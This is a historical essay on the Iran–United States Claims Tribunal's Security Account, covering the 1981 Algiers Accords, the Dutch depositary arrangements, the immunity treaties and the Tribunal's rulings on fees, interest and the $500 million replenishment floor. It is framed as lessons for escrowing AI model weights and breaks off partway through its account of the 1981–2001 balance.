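# The Security Account of the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal and what it suggests for escrow of AI model weights

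## The 1981 settlement and the claims it had to pay

The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal is an arbitral body in The Hague. Iran and the United States created it in January 1981, in the same agreement that freed 52 Americans whom Iran had held hostage for more than fourteen months. It was set up to decide claims arising from the break between the two countries, including those of American companies that had lost contracts and property in the Iranian revolution. Its binding decisions on these claims are called awards, and they often order one party to pay. So that winners could collect, the two governments put $1 billion of Iran's money into a Security Account at a Dutch bank, and Iran promised to top it up whenever the balance fell below $500 million.

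In an escrow, a third party holds something of value, usually money, and hands it over only when a condition that both sides agreed on beforehand is met. In a weight escrow, a third party would hold the weights of an AI model, which are the numbers learned in training that let their holder run the model with suitable software and hardware. The third party would release the weights to a beneficiary on a stated condition, for instance if a supplier withdrew access it had promised.

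Governments that depend on foreign AI models face a version of the problem that Iran and the United States had in 1981. A promise is worth little when the party making it may come to see the other as an enemy, and that party's own courts are a poor place to seek a remedy. The Security Account placed money to back the promise with a third party in advance. Iran kept replenishing the account for years while the two states had no diplomatic relations, which makes it worth studying for anyone designing a guarantee of AI access.

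### The seizure, the freeze and the lawsuits

For thirty years after the Second World War, the American and Iranian governments encouraged business between their countries. Iran's ruler, Shah Mohammed Reza Pahlavi, granted oil concessions to American companies, borrowed from American banks and hired American contractors. Oil exports worth more than $20 billion a year by 1978 paid for much of this, according to a history of the crisis by the U.S. Department of Justice. In January 1979 the Shah fled a revolution. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini took power, and in June his government began nationalizing banks, shipyards and other industries. In ADST's oral history *The Iran Hostage Crisis* (2022), Mark Feldman, the State Department lawyer who later drafted the claims agreement, recalls that many of the American claims arose before the U.S. embassy was seized.

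On 4 November 1979, shortly after the Shah arrived in New York for medical treatment, several hundred demonstrators overran the United States embassy in Tehran and took 63 Americans hostage. Iran held 52 of them for 444 days. On the morning of 14 November, after news that Iran meant to withdraw its money from American banks, President Jimmy Carter froze the assets of the Iranian state and its central bank, Bank Markazi. The freeze covered dollar deposits in American banks, including their foreign branches, but not the property of private Iranians. A day later, Iran's acting foreign minister announced that Iran had nationalized all American assets in the country.

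Accounts of how much money Carter froze differ widely. The U.S. Department of Justice puts it at nearly $6 billion, while Feldman remembers estimates of up to $12 billion and a final figure of around $9 billion. The sums the United States later handed over fit Feldman's figures better. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000) gives about $8 billion in January 1981 and another $2.038 billion that August, though part of this was interest.

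A freeze keeps money in place without paying anyone. At first, the Treasury's regulations voided any court process against Iranian property that the Treasury had not licensed. In late November 1979, as hopes of a quick release of the hostages faded, it licensed private parties to sue, partly to put more pressure on Iran. The license also covered attachments, court orders that hold a defendant's property before trial so that something is left to pay a judgment. Courts still could not enter judgments, and the Treasury could revoke any license at any time.

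Creditors sued quickly, filing 159 actions by 5 March 1980 and about 400 in the end, with several billion dollars at stake. One came from Dames & Moore, an American firm whose subsidiary had carried out site studies for a nuclear power plant in Iran. Iran's Atomic Energy Organization had ended the contract in June 1979, and the firm said it was still owed $3,436,694.30 plus interest. It sued in California on 19 December 1979 and obtained attachments against the property of several Iranian banks.

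It is uncertain whether such attachments were valid. American law protected a foreign state's property from attachment before judgment unless that state had explicitly waived the protection. The creditors argued that a 1955 treaty of friendship between the two countries contained such a waiver, but a number of courts found its language not explicit enough. One New York judge upheld the attachments on a theory the American government had never argued, that the freeze itself had suspended Iran's immunity.

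The lawsuits were awkward for the US government too, because it wanted the frozen assets free to trade for the hostages, and each attachment gave a private creditor some hold on those assets. In the summer of 1980 it asked the courts to pause hundreds of cases. A federal court in California agreed to pause 20 of them, but one in New York refused to pause 96. Feldman told ADST that the attachments were "a two-edged sword" because they put pressure on Iran to settle but also made a settlement harder to reach.

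### The exchange made through Algeria

In September 1980 Khomeini named four conditions for releasing the hostages. He wanted the Shah's wealth returned, American claims cancelled, the frozen assets released and a promise that the United States would stay out of Iran's affairs. Iran's parliament adopted the conditions on 2 November. The two governments had no direct diplomatic channel, and Carter's administration had long been working through official and unofficial go-betweens (U.S. Department of State, 2020). Algerian officials now took on that role, carrying American proposals to Tehran and Iranian replies to Washington. American and Iranian negotiators never met face to face during these talks.

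In December 1980 Iran accepted arbitration and an escrow account, but also demanded $24 billion. Carter's negotiators ignored the figure and kept talking, and by 15 January 1981 the two sides had agreed on $7.955 billion for immediate transfer. Iran still refused to sign a joint document with the United States, so Algeria issued two declarations, and each government separately adhered to them on 19 January. These are the Algiers Accords, which the Tribunal calls the Algiers Declarations. The General Declaration contains the main exchange, and the Claims Settlement Declaration creates the Tribunal.

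The *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981) required Iran to release the hostages. In return, the United States undertook to restore Iran's finances, so far as possible, to their state before the freeze, lift its trade sanctions and withdraw its case at the International Court of Justice. Most important for the creditors, it would also end all American lawsuits against Iran, nullify the attachments, bar new suits and send the claims to binding arbitration. According to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, Iran could not recover its assets while courts had attached them, and once the attachments were lifted the creditors needed somewhere else to take their claims. The hostages had no such alternative, because the United States gave up their right to sue Iran as one of the terms of their release.

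Neither government would perform first, so they used an escrow. The United States moved $7.955 billion to an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. Once the full amount had arrived, Iran had to release the hostages, and once Algeria certified that they had left Iran, its central bank ordered the payout. If either government had called off the deal before the hostages left Iran, the money would have gone back to the United States. Of the total, $3.667 billion repaid loans from groups of banks that included American ones, and $1.418 billion stayed in escrow to cover other bank debts and disputed sums. Iran received the remaining sum, about $2.87 billion, immediately.

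This first escrow only had to last until the hostages had been flown out. The arbitration would take years, and each government had reasons to doubt how the other would behave once the hostages were home and the freeze was lifted.

The Americans' strongest reason was Iran's conduct before the International Court of Justice. In December 1979 the court unanimously ordered Iran to free the hostages, and in May 1980 it gave final judgment against Iran. Iran sent no one to either hearing and ignored both rulings. It might ignore a new tribunal's awards too. Feldman and a colleague therefore wrote their draft on the assumption that Iran might never appear in The Hague. They wanted a procedure that could reach a decision without Iran, and awards that were, if possible, "funded in advance". The Americans also did not want the claims to end up in Iranian courts. Feldman thought that Iran's courts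 after the revolution could no longer do the job that American contractors had bargained for when they signed under the Shah.

After American judges had tied up its deposits for a year, Iran insisted on receiving its money at the moment the hostages left. The American negotiators told it that this was impossible for deposits in commercial banks inside the United States, because the creditors who had attached them would go straight to court. Iran was also unwilling to give up its own courts, and at the last moment its parliament barred the Tribunal from hearing claims under any contract that gave Iranian courts sole jurisdiction. The Americans did not know how many contracts this covered, but they had run out of time and accepted it.

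Governments had often settled claims more simply, with the debtor state paying one lump sum that the creditor state divided among its citizens. China had agreed to pay $80.5 million on these terms in 1979. But a lump sum requires the two sides to agree on roughly what the claims are worth, and in this case nobody could produce firm figures. Arbitration let them postpone that question. It also meant that Iran would owe an unknown amount at unknown dates, which the Security Account had to provide for.

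### The Tribunal

The Tribunal has nine members. Iran appoints three, the United States appoints three, and those six choose three more from other countries, one of whom serves as President. Most cases go to a chamber of three, with one member from each group. The full Tribunal decides disputes between the two governments and any important question that a chamber refers to it. Under the Accords, the Tribunal uses the arbitration rules of the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, which allow a majority to make an award, so one side's members cannot block a decision by withholding their votes.

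Americans can claim against Iran, and Iranians against the United States, over debts, contracts, expropriations and other measures affecting property. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal calls these private claims. Neither government can open a case against a citizen or company of the other, but a government sued by one can bring a counterclaim arising from the same contract or event. At Iran's request, the drafters also excluded American companies controlled by owners from third countries.

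Private claims had to reach the Tribunal by 19 January 1982, so their number is fixed. About 1,000 were for $250,000 or more, and the claimants argued these themselves. About 2,800 were for less, and the claimants' governments presented these. A lump sum eventually settled the small claims, as Feldman had always hoped.

The governments can also bring cases against each other. Official claims, which the Tribunal labels B claims, concern goods and services that one government had contracted to buy from the other. Iran insisted on including them so that it could claim for aircraft that the Shah had bought and the United States had not delivered. Feldman remarked in 2021 that the Tribunal was still working on these claims. Another category, A claims, covers disputes over what the Accords mean or whether a government has kept to them. These have no filing deadline, so the Tribunal could still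 take up a dispute about the Security Account in the 1990s. The Tribunal also hears certain claims between American and Iranian banks.

All awards are "final and binding", and a winner can ask the courts of any country to enforce one. Americans who win against Iran can collect from the Security Account, but Iranians who win against the United States have no such fund. Iran later complained of this before the Tribunal, adding that no state had ever had to give such a guarantee in international litigation. Feldman, who drafted the agreement, also calls the fund unprecedented. The United States replied that the imbalance was part of an exchange, since it had accepted the account in place of every restraint on Iranian property in force on 19 January 1981.

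### The end of the attachments

Creditors who held some of those restraints had not agreed to any exchange. Dames & Moore continued its suit after the hostages came home, and the court in California awarded it the full amount with interest. The firm then tried to have Iranian property in Washington State sold to pay the judgment. By then President Ronald Reagan had ratified Carter's orders cancelling the attachments and had suspended all claims that could go to the Tribunal. The California court halted the collection and lifted the attachments. In April 1981 the firm sued the American government, arguing that the President had no power to cancel the attachments or suspend the claims.

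The U.S. Supreme Court took the case, *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), without waiting for the appeal court to rule, because Iran could treat the United States as in breach if the assets had not moved by 19 July. It ruled for the government. On the attachments, it reasoned that a statute on emergency economic powers let the President nullify rights in foreign property and order its transfer, and that the creditors had obtained their attachments under licenses that were revocable from the start. It added that a freeze is meant to give the President a "bargaining chip", which he would lose if creditors could attach the assets one by one.

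Suspending the claims themselves was harder to justify, since the justices could find no statute that clearly allowed it. They relied on a long history of presidents settling citizens' claims against foreign states with Congress's acquiescence. The suspension was also easier to uphold because creditors were getting another forum, and any claim outside the Tribunal's jurisdiction would revive in American courts. The last point mattered to Dames & Moore, whose contract sent unresolved disputes to Iranian courts, so its claim might fall under the exclusion that Iran's parliament had demanded. The justices left open whether the government owed compensation for suspended claims. They ruled that it owed none for lost attachments, but Justice Lewis Powell thought that ruling premature and possibly wrong.

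Whether the settlement left creditors better off depends on how much they would have recovered through their attachments. The government argued in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (1981) that many now had a much better chance of recovery, because Iran had agreed to arbitrate and so given up the immunity defenses it could have raised in court. That is a fair point, given how American judges had been reading the 1955 treaty. But attachments had at least kept particular assets in the United States. In August 1981 the $2.038 billion from American banks' domestic branches, much of it attached by creditors, left the country. About half went to Iran, and the other half became the Security Account, a single fund for all successful claimants. Dames & Moore's lawyer had pointed out the weakness at oral argument before the U.S. Supreme Court, saying that claimants would have some security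 "if the agreement was carried out".

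## Choosing who holds the money

To carry out the agreement, the two governments needed a bank that both would trust with $1 billion. They divided the job between institutions in two other countries. The Central Bank of Algeria became the Escrow Agent, and the account is in its name. A new Dutch company, the N.V. Settlement Bank of the Netherlands, became the Depositary, which holds the money. Bank Markazi and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York also signed the contract. The New York Fed signed as fiscal agent of the United States, meaning that it handles money for the government. Neither Bank Markazi nor the New York Fed can order money out of the account.

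### From the Accords to the Technical Agreement

Under the General Declaration, Iran and the United States had to choose a "mutually agreeable central bank" at once and settle terms with it within 30 days. The United States then had until 19 July 1981 to move Iran's deposits out of American banks. The governments chose De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, but they missed the 30-day deadline by months. In *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (1982), the Dutch foreign minister, Van Agt, told parliament that nobody had approached the Netherlands until May 1981.

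That left the Dutch about two months. Their central bank needed special permission to do the work. Iran's creditors might also try to attach the money in Amsterdam, as they had in New York and California. Because the Netherlands was not a party to the Algiers Accords, the Accords did not require its courts to stop them.

A royal decree of 9 July 1981 gave De Nederlandsche Bank permission to found a separate company for financial tasks under the Accords and to hold office in it. The decree was published in the official gazette, the Staatsblad, as *Besluit van 9 juli 1981, houdende goedkeuring van uitbreiding van de werkzaamheden* (1981). Its only stated ground was the public interest, but a separate company has practical advantages. Iran's money would be held separately from the Dutch central bank's own funds, in a bank with no other business, and the Dutch could close the company once the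 last award was paid. De Nederlandsche Bank manages the company, so a newly founded firm could satisfy the treaty's requirement for a central bank.

Protection from creditors required treaties. The Netherlands made them by exchange of notes, a quick procedure in which an embassy proposes a text and the foreign ministry accepts it in reply. It exchanged notes with the United States on 10 July, with Algeria on 10 and 13 July, and with Iran on 13 August. As with the Accords in January, separate documents meant that Iran and the United States did not have to sign the same one. Algeria needed its own treaty because its central bank would control an account in the Netherlands and could otherwise be sued there.

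The negotiators agreed on the text of the American and Algerian notes only a few days before 19 July. That was too late for the Dutch parliament to approve them first, so the notes took effect immediately and the government sought approval in September 1982. The government had meant to include the notes in a broader treaty on the Tribunal's presence in the Netherlands, but by then it had given up waiting for one. In December 2025 the Dutch government's legal database, Overheid.nl, still listed the American notes as in force.

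The four banks signed the Technical Agreement on 17 August 1981, four days after the Iranian exchange, and the money moved the same day. This was almost seven months after the Accords and four weeks after the July deadline.

### What each bank may do

Algeria's central bank holds the account as Escrow Agent, and the Depositary moves money on its instructions. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal noted in *Case A/1* (1982), a decision on several disputes about the account, that the Escrow Agent may not act outside the written instructions that govern the account. It cannot pay a claimant just because it finds the claim fair, or return money to Iran just because it finds the balance excessive. If the instructions don't cover a matter, it cannot act. The four banks had not agreed who should receive the interest, so the interest accumulated in a separate Interest Account, and the Tribunal decided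 in 1982 that it should stay there.

The Depositary has even less to decide. It keeps the accounts, invests the money within set limits and notifies the other three banks when the balance falls below $500 million. It may not keep any of the earnings, so it gains nothing by taking more risk or holding the money longer. It receives a fixed monthly fee.

Bank Markazi must make new deposits promptly when the Depositary reports a shortfall. It may use the Interest Account for this without asking the United States. Otherwise, Iran cannot use the money until the Tribunal's President certifies that all awards against Iran have been satisfied. Iran then receives whatever is left.

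The New York Fed pays the American share of the costs and receives the same notice of a shortfall as the others. It can bring a legal claim if another bank breaks the contract, but it cannot collect an award by debiting the account.

The two governments together have more freedom than any one bank. The Tribunal's ruling on the interest, for instance, left them free to agree on something else. So Iran and the United States could adapt the arrangement if they cooperated. Otherwise, it would keep running on the instructions of August 1981.

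### Protection from creditors and lawsuits

The American notes, printed in the Dutch treaty series, the Tractatenblad, as *Notawisseling tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Regering* (1981), limit the Security Account to securing and paying claims in accordance with the Tribunal's awards. A creditor with some other grievance against Iran therefore has no claim on the money. The Depositary carries out only the tasks listed in the notes and the Technical Agreement. It may not invest the money in the United States or Iran, where a hostile government could freeze it.

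The money is immune from attachment, including any part that the Depositary has placed with other institutions. This immunity applies in both countries that exchanged the notes, so American and Dutch courts must respect it. The Iranian notes, also in the Tractatenblad (1981), go further by ruling out both attachment before judgment and the enforcement of court judgments against the money. They also make each government responsible for giving effect to the immunities in its own country.

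This protection has a gap because the notes bind only the countries that signed them. If the Depositary placed part of the money with a bank in another country, the courts there would owe it no immunity under the notes. The governments made such a placement more likely by keeping the money out of the United States and Iran. The money was safest on deposit in the Netherlands.

The two Dutch banks have their own immunity from suit. It covers claims about the presence of the money in the Netherlands, about their help in setting up and managing the account, and about anything they do or fail to do in carrying out their tasks. The notes also bar a creditor who wins such a case abroad from enforcing the judgment in the Netherlands. Either bank can plead its immunity in court without waiving it.

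Algeria's central bank has similar immunity, but only in the Netherlands. Under the Algerian notes in the Tractatenblad (1981), it loses this immunity when it brings or joins a case in a Dutch court. It must then accept the court's authority over the whole case, including counterclaims arising from the same facts.

These were promises between states, and a Dutch creditor's lawyer might still have tried to attach the money or sue the banks. In the Netherlands, attachments and lawsuits begin when a bailiff serves papers. Normally the justice minister would warn a particular bailiff that serving certain papers would breach the country's international obligations. But nobody could predict which bailiff Iran's creditors would hire, and it was doubtful whether the minister could warn all bailiffs. The government therefore used a royal decree, published in the Staatsblad as *Besluit van 13 juli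 1981, houdende een verbod aan de deurwaarders* (1981). It ordered every bailiff to refuse to serve papers for an attachment of the money or for a suit covered by the two banks' immunity, and it freed bailiffs from liability for refusing.

The decree took effect on 16 July, three days before the deadline. The exceptions to the ban depended partly on the Technical Agreement, but the work was so rushed that the justice minister admitted in his explanatory note that he did not yet know what the agreement would contain. A second decree, in October, covered suits against Algeria's central bank.

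This was much firmer protection than Iranian deposits had in the United States, where protection had depended on how each judge read the law. In the Netherlands, the bailiff would stop a creditor's papers before any judge had to interpret the law.

Making separate treaties led to texts that did not match. The Raad van State (1982), the council that advises the Dutch government on legislation, pointed out two differences. Only the American notes expressly ban investment in the United States and Iran, while the Iranian notes leave investment to the Technical Agreement. The Iranian notes also have a clause on paying settlements out of the account if the two governments agree or the Tribunal so decides. The council wanted the government to explain what these differences would mean for De Nederlandsche Bank, which had to obey both texts.

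Van Agt replied that the difference would mean nothing in practice. Both texts limited where the money could go, one directly and the other through the banks' contract. The clause on settlements only recorded Iran's side of a disagreement that was already before the Tribunal. His answer is reasonable, but it holds only because all the treaties refer to a single contract among the four banks, the Technical Agreement. Without it, the two governments would have pointed the Depositary to different sets of rules.

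### Article 18(b) and disputes among the four banks

Complete immunity would have made the contract useless, because no bank could have enforced it against another. The notes therefore allow the Technical Agreement to make exceptions, and Article 18(b) contains some. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal reproduced the article in its decision of 2000.

If the banks cannot settle a dispute amicably, any of them may take it to the competent court in Amsterdam, to the Tribunal, or to a court in another country where the defendant has a permanent business establishment in its own name. The banks waive their immunity only for actions that one of the four brings in these venues. An American company that thought the Depositary had mishandled its award could not rely on the waiver.

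Only the Amsterdam court can hear a case against the Depositary. The article gives no reason, but a Dutch bank would have good reasons to want this. Iran and the United States appoint most of the Tribunal's members, and the Netherlands appoints none. The Depositary also works under Dutch decrees and treaties that Dutch judges are best placed to apply. With a single forum, it could not receive conflicting orders from the Tribunal and a court.

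The article adds that a Tribunal decision does not bind the Escrow Agent or the Depositary if it "adversely affects its rights or privileges under this Agreement". The Tribunal can tell Iran to top up the account or tell the two governments how to divide a bill, but it cannot cut the Depositary's fee or remove a protection that Algeria's central bank negotiated for itself. Both institutions were serving two hostile states, and without this clause those states could have used their own tribunal to rewrite the terms. As worded, the exception covers only the holders' rights and privileges, so neither could use it to refuse an ordinary payment because it disagreed with the award.

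The reach of Article 18(b) in disputes between the New York Fed and Bank Markazi is less clear. In 1993 the New York Fed joined the American government in a claim that Iran had let the balance fall too low. Iran objected that the Technical Agreement bound only the four banks, that Article 18(b) covered only disputes about the agreement's procedures, and that the New York Fed had not first tried to negotiate. The American side replied that the article gave the Tribunal jurisdiction over the two banks, with the knowledge and consent of both governments. The Tribunal left the question open because it could decide the case on the American government's own claim under the General Declaration.

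### Who pays the Depositary and who covers its losses

The Depositary charged $150,000 a month, or $1.8 million a year, which was 0.18 percent of the opening balance. The banks agreed on this fee in the Technical Agreement but not on who should pay it, which they left to the Tribunal.

The two sides would each pay half of the Depositary's fees until the Tribunal decided how to split them. The New York Fed would pay $75,000 a month on demand, and the Depositary would deduct the other half from the interest before crediting the rest to the Interest Account. If the Tribunal later chose a different split, the two sides would settle the difference through a special account at Algeria's central bank. The Depositary could therefore collect Iran's half without relying on Iran to send a payment, which was prudent because Iran might stop cooperating.

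Iran argued before the Tribunal that the United States should pay all the costs of the Security Account. The United States had agreed in January 1981 to cover the Bank of England's costs for the hostage escrow, and Iran saw no reason for that to change when the Security Account moved to the Netherlands. Iran also said that it got nothing from the account, which existed to pay Americans and deprived Iran of a large sum. The United States wanted Iran to pay at least half. It argued that the account gave Iran an efficient way to pay its debts, and that Iran would have had to pay to manage the money wherever it was held.

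In August 1982 the Tribunal ordered an equal split. The two governments already shared the Tribunal's own expenses equally, and the account was part of the same arrangement. The Technical Agreement also divided equally the smaller cost of valuing any bank securities placed in the account. Iran had not been a party to the Bank of England contract, so the United States had needed to make that promise alone. The Tribunal was not persuaded by the argument over who benefited. It observed that the account also paid off Iran's obligations, but that it was not useful to weigh one term of a package deal in isolation.

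The governments also disagreed about who would indemnify the Dutch banks for any loss their role caused them. Iran again wanted the United States to do so alone. The United States agreed to share responsibility but wanted each government to answer to the other according to its fault. The Tribunal made them jointly and severally liable, so the banks can recover a whole loss from either government. It declined to decide how the governments should divide the loss between them until a real case arose.

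This protected the Depositary well, because it could pursue the government more likely to pay without having to prove which one was to blame. A holder with less protection might have hesitated to make a payment that one government disputed, since a mistake could have cost it far more than its fee.

### Other places the money could have gone

Custody is divided between Algeria's central bank, which can order payments, and the Depositary, which holds the money but has no authority to choose who gets it. Giving both roles to a single custodian was the simplest alternative. It would have meant fewer treaties, a shorter contract and probably a quicker start, but pressure on one government or one bank might then have been enough to release the money improperly.

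The division is less helpful when the danger is that nobody pays. Either institution could stop a payment by doing nothing, so adding a second one created another point where a payment could stall. The Americans most feared not being paid, and they had to rely on binding instructions and the possibility of a lawsuit to prevent that. The split made sense mainly because both holders had so little discretion.

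Britain could probably have taken the Dutch role. The Bank of England had already held the hostage escrow, and its contract allowed the Security Account to stay there temporarily, though this never happened. The two governments still relied on the arrangement fifteen years later for a $70 million payment, in a settlement that the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1996) recorded. However, the Security Account would have needed the same kind of legal protection in Britain for much longer.

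A commercial bank would have been a worse choice than the Settlement Bank, which had no other customers to lose. Large international banks were themselves creditors of Iran. Most also had business in the United States, and Carter's freeze had shown that an American bank could not protect a deposit by keeping it in a foreign branch. A bank from another country with a New York office would still have had to worry about American courts and regulators. A commercial bank could also have failed, or decided that a small fixed fee was not worth the political trouble.

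The remaining option was a bank in Iran or the United States. A bank in Iran would have defeated the purpose for American claimants, who wanted money that Iran could not withhold. A bank in the United States would have suited them, but Iran had little reason to trust one after the freeze.

Another fund gives some idea of how this might have gone. Under the Accords, the New York Fed received Iranian money to repay bank loans, and some was left over. The Accords had no specific rule for the surplus. In August 1986 the Tribunal held that the United States had to return whatever it did not need for the remaining claims, and told the two sides to negotiate the amount. They failed to agree, and in May 1987 the Tribunal ordered the United States to transfer most of the surplus.

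The United States complied. The Los Angeles Times, in *The World* (1987), reported, citing Iran's official news agency, that $454 million arrived a week after the order. Iran did get its money back from American custody, but it had to wait more than six years after the Accords and win a case first. By then, according to the Los Angeles Times, in *U.S. to Return $454 Million in Iran Funds*, Iran had cited the dispute as one explanation for the kidnapping of Americans in Lebanon by pro-Iranian groups, and the State Department had to deny that it was paying ransom.

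Other Iranian government money stayed frozen in the United States for much longer. A Dutch minister's letter to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2016) described a settlement in which the United States would pay $1.7 billion, including funds frozen since 1981. That money was not security for awards, so the comparison is loose, but the American government still asked the Netherlands, as the Tribunal's host, to help carry out the settlement.

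## Setting the size and the duty to top up

The Depositary could pay awards only from the money in the Security Account, so American claimants depended on the size of the initial deposit and on Iran refilling the account as awards drew it down. Paragraph 7 of the General Declaration covers both.

### How Paragraph 7 works

As each transfer from the American banks reached the Depositary, half had to go to Iran and half to the Security Account, until the account held $1 billion. Everything after that went to Iran. The split let Iran start getting its money back before the account was full.

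The split also meant that the account could reach $1 billion only if at least $2 billion arrived. Half of the $2.038 billion that came in August 1981 was $1.019 billion, which was $19 million more than the account needed, and Iran received the remaining $1.038 billion. If the American banks had held too little to fill the account, Paragraph 7 would not have obliged Iran to make up the difference.

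The Technical Agreement divides the fund into three accounts, as the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal explained in 2000. Account A received the money from the United States. Account B received the $1 billion, and people usually mean its balance when they refer to the balance of the Security Account. Account C is the Interest Account. Only money in Account B counts towards the $500 million floor, so interest in Account C does not count until Iran has it transferred to Account B.

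Under Paragraph 7, the money in the account both secures claims and pays them, and the Tribunal has treated these as separate purposes. Claimants who have already won need the account to pay them, but the minimum balance exists mainly to assure claimants whose cases are still years from a hearing that money will be there later.

After a notice of shortfall, Bank Markazi has to restore the account only to the $500 million floor, not to the original $1 billion. If the account held $520 million and paid a $50 million award, Iran would owe $30 million. Awards can therefore use up the first $500 million before Iran has to add any money, and after that Iran has to replace roughly what each award takes out.

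Tying the duty to a notice was sensible, because it left no room to argue about whether Iran knew of the shortfall. The requirement to deposit "promptly" is weaker, because neither Paragraph 7 nor the matching clause of the Technical Agreement sets a number of days or a penalty for paying late.

The floor stays at $500 million until the President's final certification, even when only a few claims remain. In 1986 the Tribunal pointed out that a substantial sum would therefore still be in the account when its work ended. If Iran kept its promise, most of that last $500 million would never go to claimants. Iran would not lose this money, but it would be unable to use it for decades.

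### Why the account did not cover every claim

Both figures appear in a written message Iran sent to the United States on 21 December 1980, four weeks before the Accords. In it, Iran offered to deposit "an initial cash guarantee" of $1 billion with the Algerian government and to keep it from dropping below $500 million.

The negotiators later disagreed about whose idea this was. Behzad Nabavi, Iran's chief negotiator, testified before the Tribunal in 1999 that Iran had offered the account voluntarily, to show that the new regime honored its obligations. William Lake, one of the main American drafters, testified that the United States had asked for security. Both accounts could be true, since the Americans could have asked for security and Iran could have responded by proposing the figures. The Tribunal did not need to decide, because it found the text clear.

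No total of what Iran would owe existed, so neither number could have been based on one. Covering every claim in full would have taken several billion dollars, but only the $2.038 billion was left to fund an account after the hostage escrow. Even if Iran had given up its half, that sum would not have covered the roughly $2.52 billion the account had paid out by September 2001.

Full cover is also wasteful because it sets money aside for claims that fail. The Tribunal had dismissed 50 claims by November 1986, and claimants have good reason to ask for more than they expect to get.

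A revolving fund avoids this by securing only the next awards. The Tribunal decides claims one at a time over many years, so the account needs only enough to pay the awards that fall due before Iran's next deposit arrives. This ties up far less of Iran's money. But claimants are secured only up to the account's balance. Beyond that, they depend on Iran's promise to refill the account, which is the kind of promise the Americans had wanted to avoid relying on.

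A fixed deposit of $1 billion, with no duty to top it up, would have been simpler. It would have capped Iran's exposure and removed any need to press Iran for further payments, but it would have covered only about 40 percent of what the account had paid by 2001. It would also have favored claimants who were heard early. President Reagan reported to Congress in *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives* (1986) that the account had paid out about $681 million by 1 November 1986. At that date, 251 of the larger American claims were still pending. With a fixed deposit, those claimants would have been competing with everyone who had a small claim for the remaining $319 million.

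The small claims were not trivial either. *The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (Seifi 1990) counts 2,777 of them from the American side. At the limit of $250,000 each, they could have reached about $694 million before interest. Nobody would have expected them all to succeed in full, but in theory these claims alone could have exceeded the floor.

The two governments could also have chosen a guarantee that shrank as the Tribunal decided its cases, but they set a constant floor of $500 million. That looks excessive when only a handful of claims remain, and Iran argued in the 1990s that states giving similar security had usually been allowed to reduce it over time. The Tribunal replied that the governments could have written a decreasing guarantee into the Accords and had chosen a constant floor instead.

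It also had a practical objection, which matters more for anyone designing such a fund. Judging how much security is still enough requires knowing how much the remaining claims are worth, and the only reliable way to find out is to decide them. Iran valued the last private claims at no more than $62 million before interest, while the United States valued everything still pending, including a counterclaim of its own, at more than $500 million. If the guarantee had shrunk as cases closed, the two governments could have had that argument each time.

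A cruder formula could have avoided most of it. The Accords could have lowered the floor to the face value of all pending claims and counterclaims, plus a margin for interest, once that total dropped below $500 million. A clerk could have calculated this without judging who was likely to win. Face value is a poor estimate of what a claim will be awarded, but it errs toward holding too much, which is safer for claimants. The governments would still have had to agree in advance on which counterclaims counted.

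Counting cases instead of dollars would have been a poor way to decide how much money the account needed. By 30 June 1988, according to Seifi, the Tribunal had finished 755 of its 962 larger private cases but only 240 of the 2,887 small ones. That was less than 30 percent of all private cases, but it included most of those that could produce large awards.

### The dispute over the interest

Paragraph 7 calls the Security Account "interest-bearing" but does not say who gets the interest. On a deposit of $1 billion the interest was a lot of money, and the two governments took the question to the Tribunal as part of Case A1.

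Iran wanted the interest sent to it as it accrued. It argued that the money in the account was still Iranian property, since anything left at the end would go back to Iran. It read the $1 billion as a ceiling that the interest would push the account past, and said that a sovereign state could not take on a larger burden without explicitly agreeing to it. It added that American negotiators had proposed in August 1981 to let Iran have the interest.

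The United States wanted the interest to stay in the account and back awards as the original deposit did. It argued that the $1 billion limited only the initial funding, and that Iran owned only whatever remained after all successful claimants had collected. It also argued that banks normally credit interest to the account that earns it, and that this practice should apply because the Escrow Agent had no instruction to send the interest to Iran.

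In its decision of 3 August 1982, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal did not accept either reading. It found that the text of Paragraph 7 did not settle the point, and then looked for a common intention. It could not use the American proposal of August 1981 as evidence of one, because a court cannot consider confidential settlement offers. The governments had been very precise about other technical details of the transfers but had not mentioned this one, so the Tribunal concluded that they had never agreed on it. Banking practice did not help much either, since commercial parties would normally have dealt with interest in their contract.

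The Tribunal was left with the purpose of the agreements, which it saw as a careful balance between Iran's rights in its own money and the protection that American creditors had enjoyed through the freeze and the attachments. To avoid favoring either side, it decided that the interest would keep collecting in its own account at the Depositary and earning further interest there. Unless the governments agreed otherwise, the interest would go to Iran at the same time as the rest of the money.

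Although neither government had asked for it, the Tribunal then gave Iran the right to replenish the account from the interest without American consent. It reasoned that the money would end up paying American claimants anyway. This also gave the Tribunal an answer to Iran's sovereignty argument, since Iran would either get the interest back or use it to pay a debt it already owed.

The members were badly split. *Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (1983), a reprint of the decision and its opinions, includes a dissent on the interest by the Tribunal's President, Gunnar Lagergren of Sweden. The three American members, Aldrich, Holtzmann and Mosk, voted for the result but wrote separately. The three Iranian members knew when the signing would take place but did not attend. Five of the nine members supported the ruling on interest, the three Americans and two from third countries, and it would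 have failed if any of them had withdrawn support.

This is probably why the American members supported a ruling that gave their government less than it wanted. A member's opinion in a later case (Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, 2020) cites theirs to support joining a decision "in order to form a majority" despite disagreeing with parts of it.

The compromise gave claimants a second reserve, but a weaker one than the United States had sought. The Depositary could have paid awards directly from interest held in Account B, but it needed Iran's authorization to use interest held in Account C. The American side later recalled that Iran had assured the Tribunal during the case that adding interest to the Security Account was unnecessary because Iran would replenish the account. The interest's value as security therefore still depended on Iran keeping that promise.

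The ruling was still better for claimants than what Iran had asked for. If Iran had received the interest every month, it would have had to find new money abroad as soon as the account dropped below the floor. Instead, it had years of accumulated interest in the same bank.

### The balance from 1981 to 2001

American presidents had to report regularly to Congress on the national emergency that Carter had declared over Iran, and they included updates on the account. Little money was paid out in the early years. Reagan (1985) reported in *Message to the Congress Reporting on the National Emergency* that payments had totaled about $368 million by 15 October 1985. Since Iran had not yet had to add anything, about $632 million of the original deposit must have remained.

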